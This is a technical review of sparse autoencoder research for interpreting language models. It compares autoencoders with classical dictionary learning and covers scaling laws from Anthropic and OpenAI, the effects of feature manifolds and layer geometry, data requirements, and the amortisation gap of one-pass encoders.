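Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on 100 billion tokens. They collected activations from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of the layer that contains the model's 512 neurons. They sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and trained the autoencoders on about eight billion of the resulting activations, using each only once. Most of their detailed analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

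*Towards Monosemanticity* says that "scale really matters", but its evidence about data is mainly the team's own judgement that training on more data made the features "subjectively 'sharper'" and more interpretable. The paper has no graph of feature quality against the number of training activations. A convincing one would have been hard to draw because the team had looked for a single reliable measure of quality and found none. They relied on reading features, counting how many were active and how often, checking the reconstruction error, and testing on artificial data. The paper does show that larger dictionaries find rarer features, but that is an effect of dictionary size rather than the amount of data. Systematic measurements of scaling came the following year.

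The team also made several design changes by hand. Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. At four points in training, the researchers found these dead latents and reset them towards activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This lowered the total loss and produced more features that looked interpretable. They also let the encoder's rows differ from the atoms, and changed how the optimiser kept the atoms at unit length. They acknowledge that they didn't rigorously test each change separately, so it is unclear from the paper how much of its success came from training on eight billion activations and how much from better design.

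### What the 2023 papers compared

*Towards Monosemanticity* mainly compares the autoencoder's features with the network's neurons. One of its authors scored both on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. He gave the median neuron 0, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median sample of a feature's activations 12. In another test, Claude judged which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely, based on a description of it. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

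These differences are large, but they show only that the autoencoder improves on doing no dictionary learning at all. The paper and its appendices report no results for K-SVD or any other classical algorithm. According to the author contributions statement, the team ran its classical experiments on toy problems and on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Those experiments "clarified challenges with traditional dictionary learning", but readers can't tell how large the challenges were or whether they would have arisen on the transformer.

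A second paper from the same autumn has more baselines. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied two small multilayer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared autoencoder features with four alternatives:

- the individual entries of the activation vector
- random directions
- the directions found by PCA
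- the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compares simulation scores for 150 features per method. Each score is the correlation between a feature's actual activations and those predicted from its description. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the autoencoder scored far higher than all four alternatives. ICA, the best of the four, was level with it by layer 4, and in layer 5, the last, the autoencoder had almost no advantage. Many descriptions were poor even in the layers where the autoencoder led. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31.

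*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023) also didn't compare autoencoders with ICA on equal data. ICA ran on about 4 million activations from the residual stream, while the autoencoders trained on between 5 and 50 million. In a discussion of the paper's announcement, one of the researchers explained that they hadn't found a version of ICA that worked on graphics processors. He thought ICA might do better with more data, although it can't find more directions than there are dimensions and so would still miss rare features. Because the available software limited ICA's data, it is hard to credit the autoencoders' lead to the method alone.

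Cunningham and colleagues did control for one other unfair advantage of the autoencoder. Its latents are active only above a threshold, which removes weak and noisy activations, whereas a PCA or ICA direction is active on about half of all inputs. When they limited PCA and ICA to the autoencoder's number of active directions per token, the gap narrowed only slightly.

The scores depended on the choice of test passages. In an earlier version of the experiment, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), autoencoder features in the residual stream scored no better than the stream's individual entries when the test mixed strongly activating passages with random ones, but they beat every baseline when the two kinds of passage were scored separately. Some entries, for example, stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so in a mixed test a description such as "numeric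 values" can distinguish that passage from a random one without helping to predict the entry's value on individual tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on descriptions. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the natural next word is "Bob". They copied feature values from a version of the sentence with a different name and counted how many they had to copy to shift the model's prediction by a given amount. They had to copy fewer autoencoder features than PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

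That last result suggests that sparsity matters more than the autoencoder's architecture. So does the finding that dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as well for interpretability as larger ones, which means the advantage over PCA and ICA can't come from having extra atoms. Neither paper included K-SVD, which also produces sparse codes and could have shown whether the autoencoder had any advantage beyond sparsity.

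The preference for sparse autoencoders soon became a standard assumption. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) dismiss K-SVD and the method of optimal directions in one sentence, on the grounds that they cannot scale to large language models and may not be faithful to the models' internals. The rest of the paper is about reducing the compute that autoencoders need, by splitting a large dictionary into smaller ones and sending each activation to only one of them.

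### Can an algorithm be "too strong"?

Anthropic's second reason is the concern that a more powerful algorithm could find features the network itself can't use. Suppose an activation contains enough information to work out that a text is about Quebec, but only by a long search. If no later part of the network carries out that search, the network can't use the fact. Researchers who found a Quebec feature in the dictionary would learn something about the text but be misled about the network. Bricken and colleagues point out that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard and that the network certainly isn't doing it. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to recover about as much as such a layer can.

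The NP-hardness of exact sparse coding gives this argument little support, because the classical algorithms don't solve the exact problem either. Matching pursuit takes more computation than an autoencoder, but far less than an exhaustive search. The argument depends instead on how many steps the network itself takes to read a feature, and it assumes roughly one step, a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

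This is reasonable for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It has only one layer, and the path from its neurons to its predictions is approximately linear, so there is no later layer that could carry out a search. In a deeper model, each of the many later layers can compute something from an activation in the residual stream and pass the result on.

In the earlier example with three atoms, no single latent could be active for Quebec and inactive for French, law and a French legal text, but two layers can do this. Let s be the sum of the activation's two entries. The first layer computes u = ReLU(s − 1) and v = ReLU(s − 1.4), and the second computes ReLU(u − 2v).

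| Text | Activation | u | v | Output of second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quebec | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| French and law | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

This detector works only for these four inputs. For example, it would miss a text with both the French and Quebec features. A realistic detector would need more units, but this one shows that a network with two layers left could use a feature that a one-pass encoder can't isolate.

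If language models read some features in several steps, the autoencoder is too weak for those features and would miss them or mix them up with others. An iterative method might then describe the network more faithfully. The right strength would also vary within a model. A stronger encoder would be easier to justify in the early layers than near the last layer, where few steps remain and so Anthropic's worry would apply fully. Bricken and colleagues wanted some extra strength, so they separated the encoder's rows from the atoms because this helped the autoencoder tell similar features apart.

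*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives some reason to doubt the worry, since it reports that stronger encoders found more interpretable features in language models. But neither a feature's interpretability nor the fact that a simple encoder can read it proves that the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues tested for use directly by removing a feature for Arabic script from the activations, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This check was independent because the dictionary had been trained without any information about the model's predictions. Researchers could run the same test on atoms from K-SVD to find out whether the network uses them, without assuming how many steps the network takes to read a feature.

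## Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and after

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic measured how much sparse autoencoders improve with more compute and more latents. They found that reconstruction error falls smoothly and predictably as the number of latents grows, which made larger autoencoders seem worth training. Later research has asked whether the added latents capture new concepts or only describe the same ones in finer detail.

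### OpenAI's training recipe

In April 2024, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, a note on how much additional compute improves a dictionary and how best to allocate that compute. Two months later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a much larger study, in which they trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

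"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used the TopK encoder, which sets the number of active latents (L0) directly. With a ReLU encoder, researchers choose a sparsity penalty λ and learn the resulting L0 only after training, so comparing dictionaries at equal sparsity takes many runs. TopK also had lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and the gap widened as dictionaries grew.

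The main obstacle to training large dictionaries was dead latents, which permanently stop activating. A TopK autoencoder builds its reconstruction from only the k selected latents, so gradient descent adjusts only those, and a latent that is never selected cannot improve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had already discussed the problem in very wide autoencoders. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, and found that up to 90% died if they did nothing to prevent it.

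Two changes solved most of the problem. They started training with each row of the encoder parallel to its atom, and they added a second term to the loss:

‖y − ŷ‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Here e = y − ŷ is the error of the main reconstruction, and ê is a reconstruction of that error using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the highest scores. This trains the dead latents to capture what the live ones miss, and uses about 10% more compute. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, only 7% of latents were dead at the end of training. The fixes are hand-designed, though they contain no knowledge about concepts. Without them, most of the added latents might have gone unused.

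### The law for dictionary size and sparsity

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders after training to convergence, meaning until the error had almost stopped falling. The error is the unexplained share of the variance, n is the number of latents, and log is the natural logarithm:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

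The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it acts as a floor. At k = 32 the formula simplifies to

L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The table gives its predictions for two values of k.

| Latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 0.419 | 0.336 |
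| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 0.356 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 (2²⁴) | 0.299 | 0.231 |
| Floor | 0.199 | 0.177 |

At k = 32, a dictionary 128 times larger raises explained variance from 58% to 70%. Each doubling removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Another 128-fold increase, to about two billion latents, would lower the error only to 0.244. Using more latents per activation reduces the error much faster. For the smallest dictionary in the table, raising k from 32 to 128 helps about as much as having 19 times as many latents. The figures for 16 million latents come from the formula, because OpenAI's team didn't have enough compute to train that dictionary to convergence.

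Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens. For GPT-4, the number needed to reach convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, so 128 times as many latents need about 23 times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, so the improvement from 0.419 to 0.299 takes about 3,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue forever, because the number of tokens per latent would eventually approach zero. Convergence also doesn't mean that the atoms are correct. The classical bound, which grows with the square of the number of atoms, applies to recovering the true dictionary, which is harder than reducing the error.

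The floor surprised the researchers, since an arbitrarily large dictionary can reconstruct any activation exactly. But the formula fitted much better with a floor. The researchers suggested that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to almost pure noise. To see how noise scales, they trained autoencoders on random 768-dimensional vectors. Doubling the dictionary reduced the error by about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2 activations with similar dimensions. The apparent floor could therefore be a part of the error that falls too slowly to notice.

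With k fixed at 32, autoencoders trained on larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. If this continues, autoencoders will need more latents as models grow to keep the error from rising.

### What else improved

Because the OpenAI team doubted that errors are comparable across dictionary sizes, they also tested whether individual latents matched concepts in 61 labelled classification tasks. On GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally did better. The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary improved on these tasks throughout training, although its training did not use the labels, and the relevant features began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. This is some of the best evidence that long training improves the features as well as reducing the error.

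Another test measured how widely GPT-2's output scores changed when latents were removed one at a time. The effect was concentrated in the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream. Results on this test and the classification tasks improved as k increased, but got worse at k = 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens. GPT-2's activations have only 768 entries, so using 512 latents to represent each activation is barely sparse.

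When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, they found that a large fraction of their dictionaries' features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to more than one thing. They hoped that better techniques and greater scale would fix this, but their results don't separate the effects of the two.

### Thirty-four million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had published an even larger dictionary a few weeks earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three ReLU autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average.

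| Latents | Dead | Still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, so dictionary size alone overstates what scaling achieved. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and OpenAI's result of only 7% dead latents suggests they were right.

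They also worked out how best to spend a given compute budget. As compute increased, the loss fell approximately as a power law, and the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of training steps. But their loss combined reconstruction error with the ‖x‖₁ penalty, and they described it as only a proxy for what they wanted. They trusted it because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features.

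The features were the most persuasive part of the paper. One latent in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. A latent in the smallest dictionary responded to popular tourist attractions in general, including the bridge. This suggests that larger dictionaries have latents for more specific concepts, but a few chosen examples can't show how many of the 12 million live latents represent something new.

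### Curved features could use up the latents

A smooth scaling law would look much the same if most of the new latents found nothing new. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features in the data. If feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations and receives nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

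Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when feature i is present. In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, so one latent is enough for each. The best solution gives one latent to each of the N most common features, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features it finds. If the frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), the loss falls as N^−α. This is the kind of curve that the experiments produce.

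Some features may need more than one dimension. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week on a circle. Researchers call such a curved family of directions a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and found that adding latents, each active on a shorter arc, could keep reducing the loss until there were dozens of them. The extra latents are of little use to interpretability researchers because they all describe the same feature.

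Suppose the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. If β is smaller than α, refining common features reduces the loss more than finding rare ones, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues ran one simulation in which only the most common feature was curved and each of the others could be captured by a single latent. A dictionary with 100 million latents still found only 3 million features.

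In the model, the loss follows a power law whether β is larger or smaller than α, so a clean scaling curve doesn't show that a dictionary is finding new features. Nobody knows which case applies to language models, because neither α nor β has been measured for real features. In one reassuring experiment from the paper, the autoencoders did not keep dividing up the circle and the loss levelled off early when the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they might if a feature could be weaker or stronger. The model assumes that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, which can't be true if there are more features than dimensions.

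### Scaling differs from layer to layer

OpenAI fitted its law at one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar laws at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the 844 residual-stream dictionaries in Gemma Scope. Five sixths of the way through the models, the depth OpenAI used, the error fell as dictionaries grew at nearly the same rate as in GPT-4. It fell more slowly in the middle and final layers.

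They then tried to predict these rates from the shape of the activations. For each layer, they measured intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary), curvature (how far the activations bend away from a flat surface) and two related properties. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in the rate between layers. Curvature and scaling both change gradually with depth, so much of this match could have been a coincidence. To test this, they held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their rates from the remaining layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together still explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based only on depth.

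Curvature and intrinsic dimension are strongly correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial datasets to vary the two separately. Among those with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, 51% against 23% for dimension. The autoencoders reconstructed perfectly flat data almost without error. A sum of a few atoms lies in a flat space, so it can fit a curved surface only approximately.

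OpenAI's floor could therefore come from using a method unsuited to curved data, and not only from noise. The evidence for this from Gemma is weaker than the evidence from artificial data. Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor, so the researchers could estimate one at only six layers. Gemma Scope's larger dictionaries also had different amounts of training, which could explain some of the apparent effect of size. The study also measures reconstruction error, not how many latents cover the same curved feature.

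### Evidence that larger dictionaries keep common features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a larger dictionary keeps the features of a smaller one and adds rarer ones. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed set of true features. They then prove that a dictionary with m atoms recovers the most common true features first, if it is sparse in the right way and its error is close to the lowest possible. If latents mainly divided existing features more and more finely, the features of a small dictionary should instead disappear from larger ones.

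They tested this with TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They raised k from 32 for the smaller dictionaries to 128 for the largest. Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they instead matched latents by which texts activated them, they got 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

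A second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across each pair of dictionaries. The share of PCA directions that matched was usually close to zero and never above 15%. Since the PCA comparison used the same texts, similarity between the collections can't by itself explain why so many latents matched.

The theory also predicts that general features which disappear as a dictionary grows will eventually come back. Suppose the concepts are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent to spare, the best choice is a latent for pets in general. With two, the best choice is one latent for pet dogs and another for pet cats, so no latent is active for all pets. With three, each concept can have its own latent. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words beginning with "a". In the smallest dictionary, one latent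 responded to 96% of words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent responded to only 24% of them, but with 131,072 it was back to 95%.

This is more hopeful than the SAEBench result, where absorption got worse as dictionaries grew. Sparsity may explain the difference. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the general feature no longer disappeared. A small k favors combining "pet" and "dog" in one latent, because that uses one of the k active latents instead of two. If so, researchers who make a dictionary larger without reconsidering k may be causing the absorption.

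The proof supports scaling much less strongly than the experiments do. For a dictionary of size m, it guarantees recovery of a true feature only if that feature is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond the m most common combined. With the frequencies from the simulation of curved features, where α was 0.5, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows as the cube root of m, so a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about three times as many. Autoencoders did far better than this on simulated data.

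The results don't rule out the problem with curved features either. Under both theories, common features should appear first and stay, but the theories differ on what the additional latents represent. Peng and colleagues report that their larger dictionaries kept a similar number of broad features and added many narrow ones, but a narrow latent could represent a rare concept or a small piece of a curve. They also studied only embedding models, and suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

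### How many different activations are needed

Training on 40 billion tokens doesn't necessarily require 40 billion different activations, since an autoencoder can train on the same ones repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the total number of training activations separately from the number of different ones. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes and total budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations. For each combination, they varied the share of new activations from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it, and filled the rest with repeats. They used a form of TopK in which k = 32 is an average over many tokens.

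Very small samples gave poor results no matter how many times the autoencoder trained on them. With 16,000 latents and a training budget of 128 million activations, counting repeats, explained variance was 58% with one million different activations and 64% with 128 million. But explained variance stopped improving at sample sizes much smaller than the budget. The table shows how many different activations were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best result at the largest budget. The true threshold could be somewhat lower, because each sample size tested was double the last.

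| Latents | Different activations | Times repeated | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 72.0% |

The requirement doubles with the size of the dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of repetition with an effective number of activations:

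N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations and R is the number of extra passes over them. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and it equals 103.3 D^(−0.526), with D in thousands of latents. Suppose an autoencoder sees 20 million activations 64 times each. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents, they are worth about 466 million new ones. For one of 128,000 latents, they are worth only about 181 million. The full law, with N_eff in millions, is

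explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

According to this formula, 24% of the variance would remain unexplained at k = 32 even with unlimited latents and data. That is close to the 20% limit for GPT-4 at the same k, although both figures are extrapolations.

These results weaken Anthropic's 2023 argument that classical algorithms couldn't process enough data. If 20 million activations are enough for 16,000 latents, an algorithm that can handle tens of millions may be at little disadvantage.

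Explained variance is a poor measure of how well an autoencoder captures rare features, however, and those were Anthropic's main reason for wanting more data. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear only about 20 times in a sample of 20 million. It would have a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of one million, and repeating that sample wouldn't add it. Automated interpretability scores also needed larger samples than explained variance to level off, up to 160 million activations for the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Absorption didn't improve steadily with more varied data, and it got worse in those two dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues trained each autoencoder only once, so some of these smaller differences could be random.

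### Dictionary size in a practical task

The value of a larger dictionary also depends on the language model it is trained on. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this with unlearning. They taught four small models facts about fictional authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time. They trained ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents at every layer, found the latents most specific to that author, and suppressed 50 to 500 of them.

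Their measure, selectivity, is the increase in the model's loss on the author to be forgotten, divided by the increase on the authors to be kept. A score of 1 means the intervention raised both losses equally. The last two columns of the table give a similar ratio calculated from medians, which are less sensitive to extreme results.

| Model | Mean, 4K latents | Mean, 64K latents | Median-based, 4K | Median-based, 64K |
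|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 2.7 | 5.6 |

Larger dictionaries clearly helped in the two largest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. The apparent gain for GPT-2 Medium disappears when we compare medians. The pattern across models fits OpenAI's finding that larger language models need larger dictionaries. Hatua and colleagues also measured the overlap between the latents active for each kind of author. As the dictionary grew, the overlap fell from 94% to 33% in Llama but stayed at about 96% in GPT-2 Small. A larger dictionary seems to have separated the two kinds of author in Llama but not in GPT-2 Small.

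The experiment doesn't fully isolate dictionary size. For the GPT-2 models, the researchers made the sparsity penalty's coefficient inversely proportional to dictionary size, so the coefficient for the largest dictionaries was one sixteenth of that for the smallest. The larger dictionaries may therefore have used more latents per activation, and OpenAI's law shows that this alone can strongly affect reconstruction. The researchers also trained all the autoencoders on the benchmark's short texts about fictional authors, which are much narrower than the general text used in the other scaling studies.

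## Replacing the one-pass encoder with better sparse inference

A sparse autoencoder with more latents and more training data still has the same one-pass encoder, whereas classical algorithms take many steps to find a code. Several groups have tested whether autoencoders improve when the encoder also uses more computation.

### Why one pass can't always be enough

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, Charles O'Neill, Alim Gumran and David Klindt proved that a one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when the activations contain enough information. Suppose there are N features, at most K of them are active at once (with K at least 2), and the activations have fewer than N dimensions, M. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, shows that a search can find the right code if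 the atoms are suitable and M is at least about K log(N/K).

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million features with 100 active at once, recovering the features by search takes about 920 dimensions. A purely linear readout would need about 20,000, even to recover them approximately. A typical language model has about 4,000, enough for the search but not for the linear readout. Both estimates leave out unknown constant factors, so they are only a rough guide.

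The proof starts by assuming that some encoder recovers every code exactly. If an activation contains only feature 1, with a coefficient of 1, then latent 1 must equal 1, and it must still equal 1 when feature 2 is added. Because the encoder computes weighted sums, the score for both features together is the sum of their separate scores, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to latent 1. If its contribution were negative, ReLU would set the score to zero when feature 2 appears alone, but latent 1 would fall below 1 when both features are present.

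The same holds for every other pair of features, so each row of the encoder must be at right angles to every atom except its own. That is possible only if no atom is a weighted sum of the others, and a space with M dimensions can contain at most M such atoms. Since N is larger than M, no such encoder exists. In the earlier example with three atoms in a plane, the row for French would have to be at right angles to the atoms for both Quebec and law, and only a row of zeros meets that condition. The argument also applies to TopK, because TopK doesn't change the scores it keeps.

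The theorem is about exact recovery of all possible combinations of features, but a real network may produce only a small fraction of them. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that one-pass autoencoders can succeed with high probability if the codes come from certain random distributions and training starts close to the right dictionary. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the amortisation gap. An encoder that always finds the right atoms but gets their coefficients wrong by 1% has a gap, though an interpretability researcher might not care. In practice, some of the gap may come from poor training. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

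### Tests on artificial data

To see how much the gap matters, O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three features active each time. They compared four methods:

- an ordinary sparse autoencoder
- an autoencoder whose encoder is an MLP, with a hidden layer between the activation and the latents
- sparse coding, which has no encoder and finds each code by gradient descent
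- a trained autoencoder whose encoder they replaced with a search at test time

They scored the codes with a version of MCC that uses the correlation between true and learned coefficients instead of the overlap between atoms.

When the methods were given the true dictionary, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and a search that started from the autoencoder's code did best. When they also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding matched the true codes over 10% better than any other method. It also learned more accurate atoms than the ordinary autoencoder, as did the MLP version. But adding a search to the trained autoencoder now gave almost no improvement, which suggests that its atoms were limiting its accuracy.

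Sparse coding kept its lead over the autoencoder for nearly all the combinations of N and M they tried. The lead shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models. But their version of sparse coding was basic, and a standard algorithm from a public library did better than any of their own methods.

They also ran a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at once, but only to compare MLP encoders with the one-pass encoder. Both were trained on the true codes, and the MLPs beat the one-pass encoder by slightly more than in the small test. The sparse coding result therefore comes from small problems, and the main comparison used only 1,024 training examples.

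Better encoders cost more to run. O'Neill and colleagues count the operations needed for one activation as follows, where H is the number of hidden units in the MLP and T is the number of search steps:

one pass: 4MN + N

MLP: 2MH + H + 2HN + N + 2MN

search: MN + N + T(4MN + 2M + 11N)

With the sizes they later used for GPT-2 (M = 768, N = 16,896 and H = 8,448), this gives about 52 million operations for one pass, 324 million for the MLP and 5.2 billion for a search with 100 steps. In the test with 1,000 features, MLPs of every width overtook the one-pass encoder at about the same total training compute, so the extra layer helped only above that amount. O'Neill and colleagues report that sparse coding needed about as much compute as an MLP with 256 hidden units. That comparison is hard to rely on because their formula for sparse coding multiplies only some of its terms by the number of examples.

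### The test on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens. One came from an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, one from an autoencoder with an MLP encoder, and one from an iterative form of sparse coding that took 100 steps to find each code. For each method, GPT-4o described 500 randomly chosen features based on their strongest activations and their effect on GPT-2's output. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each description to judge which new examples activated the feature.

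| Encoder | Normalised error | Atoms per activation | Dead latents | Median F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

These results don't fully support either side. Anthropic had preferred a simple encoder partly because it was concerned that a stronger method might find features the network can't use. The MLP's features were much easier to describe than the ordinary autoencoder's, which is some evidence against that concern, since features the network can't use might be harder to interpret. The MLP also had lower error with fewer atoms. But the classical method used far more computation on each activation than either encoder and did no better than the ordinary autoencoder on interpretability.

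O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised the classical method for an experiment of this size, and think this probably explains its score. Its higher error also comes partly from using about half as many atoms. They have no explanation for the MLP's large lead. The MLP encoder had about 11 times as many weights as the one-pass encoder and needed about six times the compute per activation. For the same compute, an ordinary autoencoder could have had about six times as many latents, but they didn't train one that large. So we can't tell from this experiment whether the compute was better used on the encoder than on a larger dictionary.

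The published examples of the MLP's features include one for "to" before a verb and one for "than" in comparisons. Both are easy to recognise, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-2 uses them.

### Searching with a dictionary that is already trained

An experiment that takes less compute leaves training alone and changes only how the trained dictionary is used. Google DeepMind's interpretability team called this inference-time optimisation in a 2024 progress update. They discarded a trained autoencoder's encoder and searched for a code for each activation using the same dictionary atoms. Their search algorithm was gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit. After selecting each atom, it moves the coefficients of all the atoms selected so far one step towards the best fit, which takes less compute than refitting them exactly.

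The team mainly wanted a way to compare dictionaries without comparing their encoders. They found that autoencoders trained with a high L0 had better dictionaries, even for codes with a low L0. In a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from an autoencoder that used about 99 latents per activation. This dictionary recovered more of the loss than those trained at lower L0, even when the search could use only about 20 atoms. Researchers who want very sparse codes may therefore do better to train with more active latents and reduce the number afterwards.

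For any given L0, the search recovered more of the loss than the original encoders. But it did very badly with a random dictionary, so the quality of the dictionary still mattered. The search and the encoder gave mostly similar values for a feature's strong activations, but their values for its weak activations were barely correlated. The team inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. They published the work as early findings that didn't yet meet their standard for a paper.

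Search can also be slow. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit encoded activations about 11,000 times more slowly than the trained encoder of an ordinary autoencoder. It has to pick atoms one at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor. In one special type of dictionary, choosing all the atoms at once and then refitting only their coefficients lowered the relative error by 0.024 and was only 2.6 times slower than the encoder.

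### When the dictionary is the problem

Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary caused more of the autoencoder's errors. They used artificial data and kept some combinations of features out of training. For example, if feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training, an encoder can confuse the two without penalty, and the mistake shows up only when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

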